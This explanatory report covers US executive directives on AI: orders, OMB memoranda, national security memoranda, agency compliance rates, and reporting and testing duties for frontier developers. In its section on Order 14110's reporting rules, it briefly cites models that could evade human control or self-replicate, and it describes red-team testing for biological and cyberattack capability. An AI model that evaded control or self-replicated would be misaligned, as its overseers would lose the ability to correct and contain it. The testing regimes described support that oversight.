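# Government executive directives on AI safety, security and biological misuse: scope, enforcement and durability

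## What can a head of government order, and whom does it bind?

A directive, in the broad sense, is any instruction or formal request that a head of government, or an official acting in that person's name, issues without a new law. Presidents and prime ministers now use directives for much of their policy on artificial intelligence (AI), including how ministries may use it, who tests the most capable models, and how to keep AI-assisted intruders out of government computers. Other directives address the risk that somebody could use AI, mail-order DNA or a badly supervised laboratory to produce a dangerous pathogen. The United States has issued, revoked and replaced more of these directives than any other country, so most of the terms used here come from American law.

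In the United States, a presidential directive binds officials in the executive branch, meaning the departments and agencies that carry out federal law. Companies, universities and newspapers are outside the president's chain of command. To get them to do something, the president must use a power already granted by statute, attach conditions to funding, or persuade them.

### The instruments

A few offices do most of the federal government's work on AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turns presidential policy into rules for agencies' spending, purchasing and use of AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Michael Kratsios directs, writes government-wide research and biosecurity policy. The Department of Commerce, the cabinet department for trade and industry, houses the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary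 standards and guidelines for AI. Within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests AI models.

Presidents issue instructions in several kinds of document, and the label matters less than one might expect. Chu and Garvey's *Executive Orders* (2014) notes that the Constitution defines none of them. Executive orders are the most formal. According to Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, an entry on a 2025 AI order, they carry a number, cite the president's authority, are published in the Federal Register (the government's official gazette) and come with an OMB analysis of their budgetary impact. A memorandum can direct the same officials to do the same things. The main difference, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Executive Orders*, is that federal law requires orders to be published, with few exceptions, but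 has no general publication requirement for memoranda.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Published? | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | President | Executive agencies; private parties only where a statute allows it | Yes, with a number, in the Federal Register | A later order, a court ruling, or in many cases an Act of Congress |
| Presidential memorandum | President | The same | Often, at the president's choice | A later memorandum or order, a court ruling, or in many cases an Act of Congress |
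| National security memorandum | President | Agencies with defence, intelligence or other security work | Sometimes only in part, because some text is classified | A later presidential directive |
| OMB memorandum | Director of OMB | Agencies; contractors feel it through the terms of their contracts | Usually | A new OMB memorandum, or an order from the president to withdraw it |
| OSTP policy | OSTP, often because an order told it to | Agencies that fund research; laboratories feel it through the terms of their grants | Usually | A replacement from OSTP or the president |
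| Action plan | White House | Nobody by itself | Yes | A new plan, or plain neglect |
| Voluntary accord | President and companies, jointly | Nobody in law; the signatories have given their word | Usually | A signatory's withdrawal, or a new accord |

The table omits proclamations because they matter little here. Presidents use them for ceremonial announcements and for legal pronouncements on trade, national emergencies and federal land (Congressional Research Service, *Presidential Directives*, 2019).

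An action plan takes effect only when somebody follows it with an order, a budget or a rule. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for agencies to examine and remove burdensome regulations, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The executive orders on AI that Trump signed the same month, unlike the plan, bound officials. National security memoranda also bind agencies, but when the text is secret, outsiders cannot check what the president ordered or whether agencies complied.

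### Where the authority comes from

No statute gives the president a general power to issue executive orders. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, explains that the power nonetheless counts as inherent in the presidency, but the legal effect of an order depends on the authority behind it. Article II of the Constitution makes the president head of the executive branch, which is normally enough authority for an order about how agencies run themselves. To change the duties of people outside government, the president generally needs a power that Congress has delegated by statute. Chu and Garvey note that an order with proper constitutional or statutory authority has the force of law.

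The test that lawyers apply to a disputed order comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, a labour dispute threatened to halt steel production, and President Truman used an executive order to take control of the mills. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman the authority to seize the mills.

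Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion, a concurrence, which sorts presidential acts by what Congress has done about the subject. Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)* gives the categories in brief:

- Congress has authorised the act. The president's power is then at its highest, because it includes whatever Congress could delegate as well as the president's own authority.
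- Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome tends to depend on circumstances.
- The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. Only powers that the Constitution gives to the president, and that Congress cannot take away, will then support the act.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had already set out other ways to handle such disputes. He wrote that a claim to act against Congress "must be scrutinized with caution" (quoted in the Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion*).

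Most AI directives don't come near that line, because they tell agencies how to buy, test or use software, and a president's authority over such matters is hard to dispute. Commands to companies would be the difficult cases. If a president ordered a developer to stop training a model and cited only the Constitution, that president would be in roughly the same position as Truman, who lost even though he had a strong national security argument during a war, because he had no statute to support his order.

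Congress's power to undo an order also depends on which presidential power the order rests on. Congress can pass a law overriding an order based on power it delegated to the president, but it cannot directly revoke one based on powers exclusive to the president, according to the National Constitution Center's *Defining the President’s constitutional powers to issue executive orders*. If it cannot revoke an order, Congress can still try to withhold funding for it.

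### The standard closing clauses

Modern executive orders tend to end with the same few sentences, which have considerable legal effect even though they look like boilerplate. Section 4 of Executive Order 14434, a September 2026 order on the government's name for AI, is typical. The full text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

It begins by preserving the legal authority of each department, agency and agency head, along with the OMB director's functions on budgets and legislative proposals. So if Congress gave a decision to a particular official, the order does not transfer it to anyone else.

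Officials must also implement the order "consistent with applicable law". If a statute forbids something the order requires, the official must follow the statute. The phrase helps the government in court, because its lawyers can argue that the president never asked for anything unlawful. It also gives agencies some discretion, since their own lawyers are usually the first to decide how much the law permits.

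The same sentence makes implementation "subject to the availability of appropriations". Congress decides how much money agencies get and for what. A president can set a 60-day deadline in an order but cannot use the order to fund the staff needed to meet it. An agency that lacks the funds can cite this clause as its excuse.

Last, the order creates no right or benefit that anybody can enforce against the United States. A citizen or company that thinks an agency is ignoring the order cannot sue under it to make the agency comply, so the pressure has to come from inside the government, and ultimately from the president. People harmed by an unlawful order can still challenge it in court, as the steel companies did.

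### Three ways to reach people outside government

Presidents do influence companies and laboratories, by indirect means.

The strongest of these is a statute that already grants the power. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 invoked the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defence, to require reports from developers of very large models. Congress's grant of power was the legal basis for the duty to report, and the order put that duty into effect. This is Jackson's most favourable case for a president, but the president's authority extends only as far as the statute does, and an old statute may fit a new technology badly.

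The government funds research and buys a great deal of software, and it can write duties into the grants and contracts. Nobody has to accept the money, but whoever does takes on the duty and can usually lose the funding for breaching it. A US policy of November 2026, for instance, requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The condition applies to the researchers, but suppliers that want their business have good reason to seek certification. A laboratory with only private funding can avoid the condition, which is a serious gap if the aim is to stop the few people who mean harm. Agencies also need authority from Congress to attach such conditions.

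Presidents can also try to persuade. Presidential instruments have long served partly to state a policy view "intended to influence the behavior of private citizens" (Chu and Garvey). Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 makes it US policy to promote AI innovation and security by "working collaboratively with the private sector" (Federal Register, 2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, relies on persuasion alone. It contains promises about internal controls and outside audits, with no statute behind them.

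Promises of this kind can still have legal consequences, and the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) lists several. A company that breaks a public commitment may face a claim for deceptive practices or, if its shares trade publicly, an action for misleading investors. Customers may copy the commitments into their contracts, and courts may come to treat them as the standard of care, even for firms that never signed. These are forecasts by lawyers whose job is to warn clients. The legal mechanisms exist, but each depends on a regulator, customer or litigant choosing to use it.

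### Executive Order 14434: renaming AI

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on 29 September 2026. A week earlier he had told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports. The order concerns terminology, a less serious subject than pathogens or cyberattacks, but it is short and shows more clearly than most orders how far a president's authority extends.

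The order, as printed by Hindustan Times, requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents. Agencies need not change existing regulations, presidential actions, contracts or grants, so both names will appear in federal paperwork for years. The order also commits the executive branch not to "acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting", a phrase it does not explain.

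Some agencies moved quickly. NIST posted a notice that it was updating its communications "as directed" to use the new term, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The Securities and Exchange Commission has also changed its website. A page still dated September 2024 describes an "SI Task Force" created in August 2025, more than a year before the order (SEC, 2024).

For now, "Super Intelligence" is a new name for whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. The definition, in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives that humans set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". That probably includes spam filters, whereas researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people.

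Trump could not have changed the statutory definition in the same document, because Congress enacted it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and only Congress can amend an Act of Congress. An order that claimed to rewrite the text would fall into Jackson's least favourable category, because it would contradict a law Congress had passed. The drafters plainly knew this, since they confined the renaming to non-statutory documents and added "except where otherwise provided by law" to the interim definition. They asked for a proposal for any further change.

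That proposal was the only part of the order with a deadline. Kratsios, who is the president's assistant for science and technology as well as the head of OSTP, had 60 days in the first of those roles, until 28 November 2026, to submit draft legislative language for a federal definition of "Super Intelligence". In the draft, he had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one, propose matching changes to other statutes, and recommend any further presidential action. As of 4 December 2026 there was no public sign that he had delivered it. That is weak evidence that he missed the deadline, because the draft was due to the president and, as Arnold & Porter observe, the order leaves open whether anyone else will see it.

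The effects are speculative until Congress acts, but they could be substantial if a draft reaches Congress and passes. The commentary on Mondaq explains that agencies have built the existing definition into contract requirements, reporting obligations and grant programmes, so a broader or narrower definition would change which products those rules cover. The order does not mention overriding state AI laws, but the same commentary suggests the package might try to do so.

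The order imposes no duty on companies or the press. It directs executive departments and agencies, and it contains no penalty. A firm that sells to the government may still prefer to adopt the new vocabulary. Arnold & Porter advises companies to watch their wording in proposals and filings because of the order's line about not acknowledging the old terms, but adds that a company citing an existing statute or contract may want to keep the words that appear there. The renaming has also had some social effect. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event.

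Trump's public claims go well beyond what he signed. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", but he named no consequence. On 28 November, the day the draft definition was due, he criticised Fox News host Shannon Bream for using the old term and announced that SEC chairman Paul Atkins would "soon be making that term mandatory", referring to the new one.

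A social media post does not create such a duty, and the SEC would need statutory authority to impose one. The Straits Times describes one law that lets the agency define terms and tell companies that a similar term would mislead investors. SEC staff could also issue guidance or question companies about the wording of their filings. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking, with an analysis of what the switch would cost companies, and could face a challenge under the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to compel speech. Inquisitr's *Trump says SEC's Paul Atkins will make 'Super Intelligence' mandatory* (2026) points out that the SEC has little or no authority over broadcasters, so even a successful rule would do little about Bream.

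Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details of the plan. On 3 December the SEC issued remarks titled "Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting", which Targeted News Service carried. The agency chose its own words in those remarks, as the September order already required.

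## How do orders give AI work to agencies, and is the work done?

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, assigned scores of tasks with deadlines, while the renaming order assigned only one, to one official. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, but it is still the clearest example of how a president turns an AI policy into work for agencies, and Trump's AI directives divide up the work in much the same way.

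### How Order 14110 divided the work

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) is 36 pages long. It opens with eight principles, including that AI must be safe and secure and that the government must protect Americans' privacy. The later sections break the policy into tasks that officials can complete. A typical task names a lead official, a deadline in days from the signing, and a product, usually a document.

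| Lead | Deadline | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary of the Treasury | 150 days | Public report on how financial institutions can manage AI-related cybersecurity risks |
| Secretary of Commerce, through NIST | 270 days | Guidelines for developing and testing safe AI |
| Secretary of Defense | 120 days | Contract with the National Academies, a scientific advisory body, for a study of AI and biosecurity |
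| Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security | 180 days | A pilot project each, using AI to find and fix flaws in government software |
| Director of OMB | 150 days | Guidance on agencies' own use of AI |
| Two senior White House assistants | 270 days | Draft of a national security memorandum on AI |
| Secretary of State | 120 days | Consideration of a new rule on exchange visitors' skills |

Most tasks also name officials with whom the lead must coordinate or consult. These officials could slow the work down, but only the lead was responsible for finishing it. OMB, for example, had to write its guidance in coordination with OSTP and in consultation with a new council of agencies.

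Some deadlines depended on when another task was finished. The Chief Data Officer Council, which brings together agencies' data managers, had 270 days to write guidelines for checking whether releasing federal data could help somebody build a weapon. Once the guidelines were written, agencies had 180 days to review their data. If the council was late, the agencies' deadline moved back too, so a count of missed deadlines would include only the council's, even though the delay held up every agency.

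An order's verbs also determine how much an official must do. An official who "shall issue" a report has to produce one, but the secretary of state only had to "consider" the rule on exchange visitors, and could complete that task by deciding against it. Independent regulatory agencies such as the SEC fell outside the order's definition of an agency, so the order only encouraged them to act.

To coordinate the work, the order created a White House AI Council of 28 named officials under the president's deputy chief of staff for policy. Its job included making sure agencies acted on time, but the order set no penalty for lateness.

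Little of this applied directly to companies. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, classes the order as primarily for government. Even the requirement that developers of large models report to the government began as a task for the secretary of commerce.

### One task from start to finish

Section 10.1(b) gave the OMB director 150 days to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. The order specified much of the content under nine headings. Among other things, the guidance had to require a chief AI officer at each agency, set up governance boards at the largest ones, list the uses that are presumed to affect people's rights or safety, and set minimum safeguards for those uses.

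OMB released a draft and then issued the final text, memorandum M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, 150 days after the order. Any count of completed tasks would include this one as done on time.

But M-24-10 consisted of instructions to other agencies, so its publication started more deadlines. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) describes the first of them. Each agency had until 27 May 2024 to appoint its chief AI officer. The 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act also had to convene a governance board by that date. Plans for complying with the rest of the memorandum were due on 24 September. Agencies then had until 1 December to apply the safeguards to risky uses or stop using the AI. This task therefore did not require any agency to change or switch off a risky system until thirteen months after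 Biden signed the order.

Congress had already required much of the same guidance in the AI in Government Act of 2020, which told OMB to issue a memorandum on buying AI, reducing bias and promoting innovation by October 2021. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) reported that OMB still had not done so in late 2022. OMB issued M-24-10 about 29 months after the statute's deadline but on the exact day the order required. This is only one case, but it suggests that whether a deadline comes from a statute or an order matters less than whether someone in the White House is asking about it.

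### M-24-10 and its replacement

OMB's memoranda govern the AI that officials use in daily work such as sorting benefit claims and matching faces at airports. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), discussing Medicare, argues that risk assessments, inventories and a way to contest decisions affect whether people experience government AI as a help or as an "unaccountable gatekeeper".

In a January 2025 order, Trump told three White House officials to review everything that agencies had done under Order 14110 and gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 (Federal Register, 2025). OMB issued the replacement, M-25-21, on 3 April 2025, ten days late.

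The new memorandum keeps more of the old one than the change of president would suggest.

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | Every agency names one within 60 days | Every agency keeps or names one within 60 days |
| Governance board at the largest agencies | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
| Inventory of AI uses | Annual | Annual |
| Uses that need safeguards | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | One category, "high-impact" AI |
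| Main safeguards | Impact assessment, testing, monitoring, human oversight and public notice; for rights-impacting AI also checks for discrimination, notice to people it harms and a route to human review | Impact assessment, testing before use, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a route to appeal and feedback from users and the public |
| Waivers | The chief AI officer may grant them, with written reasons | The same; small pilot projects can also be exempt |
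| Deadline for the safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| If an agency cannot comply | It must stop using the AI | It must stop using the AI |

The largest substantive change concerns discrimination. M-24-10 required agencies to check whether a rights-impacting system treated groups unfairly and, where practicable, to let people choose a human instead. M-25-21 drops both as separate duties, but an agency's impact assessment must still address civil rights and privacy.

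The other big change was the delay. M-24-10's safeguards had applied for only four months when OMB replaced them and gave agencies another year to comply. Agencies that had put off the work could therefore delay it again, although those that had done it early could carry most of it over.

Both memoranda leave agencies considerable discretion over which systems count as risky. The definitions depend largely on whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision. If a clerk reviews each recommendation from a fraud-detection program, the agency can argue that the clerk makes the decisions, even if the clerk almost never rejects one. OMB tried to limit this discretion by listing uses it presumes to be risky, but an agency can rebut the presumption.

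Waivers have a similar weakness, because the chief AI officer who grants them also has the job of promoting AI in the agency, and will often hold another senior technology post. The officer may waive a safeguard for a particular system after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB.

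The inventories have a firmer legal basis, because Congress required agencies to publish them in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. OMB can change their form but can't abolish them. A Brookings Institution study, which the Digital Government Hub (2026) summarises, found more than 3,600 AI uses at 41 agencies in 2025, about five times as many as in 2023. Some of that growth must be new AI, but some is probably better reporting, since many agencies had published nothing a few years before. The split can't be determined from the total alone.

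### National security systems

OMB's memoranda don't cover AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes computers used for intelligence, military command and weapons. For these systems, Order 14110 gave two White House assistants 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to submit a draft memorandum to the president. Biden issued the final memorandum, National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), in October. The deadline applied to the draft, which went to the president privately, so the October date doesn't show that the draft was late.

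NSM-25 came with a framework for military and intelligence agencies that was roughly equivalent to M-24-10's rules for civilian agencies. It required chief AI officers, inventories of high-impact uses and minimum safeguards, but allowed waivers. Unlike M-24-10, it also prohibited some uses outright, such as removing human control from the steps that inform and carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

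All of this lasted until 5 June 2026, when the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It "rescinds and replaces" Biden's NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which on a plain reading includes the framework. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) also treats NSPM-11 as the successor to NSM-25.

NSPM-11 closely follows Order 14110's method. It sets out four broad policies, which it calls adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability, and lists tasks with owners and deadlines. The secretary of war had until 3 September 2026, 90 days after the signing, to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Other officials had the same period to plan for more computing power and to issue a classified annex. Tasks due within 120 days included faster purchasing of AI from several suppliers, common testing methods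 and a training curriculum.

Writing new governance rules was another of these tasks. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for those systems, had 90 days to issue a policy on AI use. The policy "should maximize consistency" with rules for civilian systems, such as M-25-21, but only "to the extent appropriate", which gave the drafters wide discretion. The old rules ended on the day of signing. Until the new policy was issued, agencies were still bound by the Constitution, ordinary law and their own internal directives, but not by the common safeguards of NSM-25.

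Opinions on the exchange differ. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises both advanced AI for the military and intelligence services and responsible use of it. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says the memorandum gives "lip service" to constitutional rights.

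The critics have a fair point. NSPM-11 forbids the use of AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but unlawful surveillance was already forbidden. A useful safeguard would specify what an analyst should test, record or refuse when the surveillance is lawful, and the memorandum leaves that to the later policy. Its only waivers concern suppliers. Agencies must try to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but an agency head can waive this requirement for up to a year.

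### How much of the work gets done

Lawrence and her co-authors were the first to check systematically whether agencies follow AI directives. They examined Trump's 2019 order on American leadership in AI, his 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act. They identified 45 separate instructions in these documents and, in October and November 2022, searched for public evidence that each had been carried out. Where the wording was ambiguous, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

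The researchers could confirm that agencies had carried out about 27 per cent of the 45 instructions. (The paper gives the number as 11, but its percentages and other totals fit 12.) Agencies had missed seven, or 16 per cent. The researchers couldn't tell either way for the remaining 26, and some agencies may have done the work without telling anyone, so the study doesn't prove that agencies ignored three-quarters of their instructions.

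Agencies can't use that excuse when the duty was to publish something. The 2019 order required agencies with regulatory powers to post plans for their approach to AI by May 2021. Eighteen months after that deadline, Lawrence and colleagues found plans from five of the 41 agencies that seemed to be covered. The 2020 order required inventories of AI uses, and 168 of 220 agencies and sub-agencies had none. An agency without AI would have nothing to list, so the researchers also looked at 49 bodies that an earlier survey had found using it. Of those, 23 had no inventory.

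Agencies seem to have carried out Order 14110 much more fully. The Biden White House said that they had missed none of the order's deadlines, but it was responsible for meeting those deadlines. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, selected 13 management and hiring requirements that were due in March 2024 and found all of them "fully implemented", Wang and colleagues report. GAO was independent of the White House, but the 13 requirements are a small part of the order. Wang and colleagues add that public efforts to verify the rest ran into more difficulty.

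Their own study covered M-24-10's demands on agencies, with data up to 20 October 2024:

- All 24 of the largest agencies published compliance plans, 19 of them by the deadline.
- Of 11 other large independent agencies, six published a plan or a statement that they did not use AI, and three of those were on time.
- Across 266 agencies and sub-agencies, only 80 had publicly named a chief AI officer, though 33 of the 35 large ones had.

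On these figures, 86 per cent of the large agencies published what M-24-10 required, against 12 per cent for the plans under the 2019 order. The comparison somewhat favours M-24-10, because it leaves out the small agencies and because OMB had made the newer duty easier to follow by saying who had to comply. But the gap is far too wide for those differences to explain all of it, so agencies did get better, at least at producing the documents.

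An agency that publishes a plan with almost nothing in it counts the same as one that publishes a detailed plan. The Department of Energy was one of the five agencies that published a plan under the 2019 order, and it wrote "None" in every section. The Department of Health and Human Services published a plan that identified 11 statutes giving it some authority over AI and more than 32 existing collections of AI-related information.

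Agencies' inventories of their AI uses can be incomplete. The Department of Homeland Security posted one that left out the face-matching system its border agency uses on travellers, even though the agency had built a public website about that system. The department had complied with the duty to publish an inventory, but anyone who relied on it would have missed one of the department's most controversial uses of AI.

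The 2024 compliance plans showed a milder form of the pattern. Of 42 agencies with plans, 25 had internal guidance on generative AI (systems that write text or make images), 14 mentioned safeguards for it, and nine explained how the safeguards worked. Wang and her colleagues measured only formal compliance and say they can't judge whether any of it was effective. Based on their interviews with chief AI officers, they warn of "compliance theater", where staff put so much effort into satisfying the rules that they have little left for the rules' purpose.

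A completed task is therefore good evidence that an agency took an order seriously enough to meet a deadline. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the work, and on its own almost no evidence about whether a federal AI system became safer. Assessing safety would require examining the systems, for instance by comparing error rates or successful appeals before and after the safeguards were introduced. None of the counts above is based on such an examination.

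### Why tasks go undone

Lack of money is the most obvious cause. The Department of Commerce called AI governance "broadly unfunded" in its compliance plan. Only 94 of 266 agencies mentioned AI activities in their budget requests for 2025. Agencies outside the Department of Defense that requested money for a chief AI officer's office asked for $270,000 on average, perhaps enough for one or two experienced people. The Department of Defense asked for $435 million, but for a much larger operation that also builds and deploys AI.

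A lack of money only partly explains the shortage of staff. Lawrence and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 2 per cent of new machine-learning PhDs went into government in 2020, while 60 per cent went into industry. Agencies mostly responded to M-24-10 by giving the title of chief AI officer to someone who already had a full-time job. This was true of 71 of the 80 officers whom Wang and colleagues identified, and only one agency, the Department of Justice, hired from outside government. This approach can make sense, since an insider knows the agency's systems and a small agency may not need a full-time officer. But officers at larger agencies told the researchers that the work could strain people with two jobs.

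Vague instructions waste the capacity agencies have. The 2020 order left unclear whether a department should list its sub-agencies' AI, and whether an agency with no AI had to say so. It defined AI broadly but exempted AI "embedded within common commercial products", which could cover much office software. Each agency had to decide for itself what the order required. Definitions were still a problem in 2024, when the Treasury complained that the federal definitions of AI kept changing.

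The 2019 order left it unclear which agencies had to write plans, so an agency that didn't want to write one could assume the order didn't apply to it. The duty fell on "implementing agencies" with regulatory authority, and a White House committee was supposed to decide which agencies those were. OMB's guidance didn't list them. The researchers asked a member of the committee and got no answer, so they made their own list of 41.

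Political scientists have studied when agencies obey presidents, and one of their main findings is that inability causes more failures than defiance does. Bolton, Potter and Thrower, whose work Lawrence and colleagues discuss, analysed 22,000 regulations that passed through OMB's review office and found that vacant leadership posts, thin staffing and heavy workloads there made it harder for presidents to advance their highest-priority rules. Research on front-line officials has reached a similar conclusion.

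Another line of theory puts more weight on incentives. Agencies have many tasks and answer to Congress and the courts as well as the president, so they tend to neglect duties that carry no penalty or lie far from their main mission. Incentives would also explain why the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which forecasts the weather, contributed 36 of the 49 AI uses in the Commerce Department's inventory. AI is central to its scientific work, and the inventory helped it argue for more funding, which it received.

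The two explanations are hard to separate, because an agency that doesn't care about a task will also not staff it. Eight agencies posted inventories or explanations soon after Lawrence and her co-authors first released their findings in December 2022. This slightly favours incentives, since it's unlikely that all eight had acquired new experts in the meantime. The researchers don't claim that their study was the cause.

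Agencies may also put less effort into an order that they don't expect to last. Trump signed the 2020 order in December, after losing the election, and an official might reasonably have guessed that the next president would drop it. Lawrence and colleagues mention this possibility but don't test it. Biden in fact kept the inventory requirement, and Congress made it law two years after the order.

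## What do the directives ask of companies that build advanced AI?

Most of the tasks in Executive Order 14110 resulted in an agency publishing something, but one required private companies to report to the government on their largest models. Since Trump revoked the order, the federal government has relied on developers to cooperate voluntarily.

| | Order 14110 (October 2023) | CAISI agreements (from August 2024) | Order 14409 (June 2026) | The Accord (September 2026) |
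|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of models above a set amount of training computation; owners of very large computing clusters | Companies that sign | Developers of models whose hacking skills pass a classified threshold, if they choose to take part | Six signatories |
| What it asks | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to models for government testing | Access to a model for up to 30 days | Technical controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
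| When | From January 2024, then continuously | Before and after release | Before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners | First milestones on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Authority | The Defense Production Act | The company's agreement | The company's agreement | The signatories' word |
| Biological risks? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

### Compulsory reports under Order 14110

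Section 4.2 of the order gave the secretary of commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require reports from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health, either as built or after easy modification. The order's examples were models that help non-experts make biological weapons, automate cyberattacks or evade human control.

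A company had to report:

- its training activities and plans, and how it protected the training from sophisticated intruders;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need in order to run it) and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of a model, and what the company had done in response.

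Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, the last item covered any tests the company had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication, so a company that had run no such tests had nothing to report for that item.

The definition of a dual-use model was too vague for a company to apply with confidence, so the order added a temporary numerical test. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual additions or multiplications), with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's weights) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations,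 just over the threshold. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when Biden signed the order, took about a fifth as many, so the threshold was mostly aimed at the next generation of models.

The order also required owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second to report the clusters' location and computing power. At full capacity, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. In practice it would take longer because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum.

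A threshold based on computation has a big practical advantage, since a company can work out before training whether its model will exceed it. But the threshold measures only the size of a training run, and a better training method may produce an equally dangerous model with far less computation. The order partly allowed for this by telling the secretary of commerce to update the technical conditions regularly.

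In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed to make the reporting duty a permanent regulation. Each quarter, companies would notify the bureau of any training run or computing cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to apply to no more than 15 companies at first.

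The bureau relied on its power to survey industry under the Defense Production Act, which is reasonably suited to collecting information but not to anything more ambitious. Neither the order nor the proposed rule required a model to pass a test, or a company to fix a fault or delay a release, so a developer that honestly reported alarming results would have complied in full. The bureau had still not finished the rule four months after proposing it, when Trump revoked Order 14110.

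### CAISI and its testing agreements

While the Commerce Department was drafting the rule, its US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, was already getting voluntary access to companies' models. The Biden administration had announced the institute in November 2023, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

The institute and its British counterpart used this access to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They examined its skills in biology, cyberattacks and software development, tested its safeguards, and published a report in November 2024. The agreements let government scientists run their own tests, which Order 14110's reports did not, but gave them no power to compel a company or block a release.

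In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but it kept its voluntary agreements and the job of testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Lutnick also made CAISI industry's main government contact for testing.

### Order 14409: up to 30 days of early access

The Trump administration's interest in pre-release access grew after Anthropic revealed that its new model, Mythos, was extraordinarily good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. Anthropic at first limited access to a handful of large technology and Wall Street companies. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the model prompted the administration to speed up its existing AI policy work under White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles.

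A draft order leaked in May, and Trump backed away from it. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, whose text is nearly identical to the draft, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences: the signed order reduces government access from 90 days to 30, where some in industry wanted 14, and adds the secretary of commerce to the officials to be consulted.

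The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* concerns "covered frontier models", which it defines without a numerical threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, decides which models qualify based on classified tests of their "advanced cyber capabilities". The director must also consult other security and technology officials.

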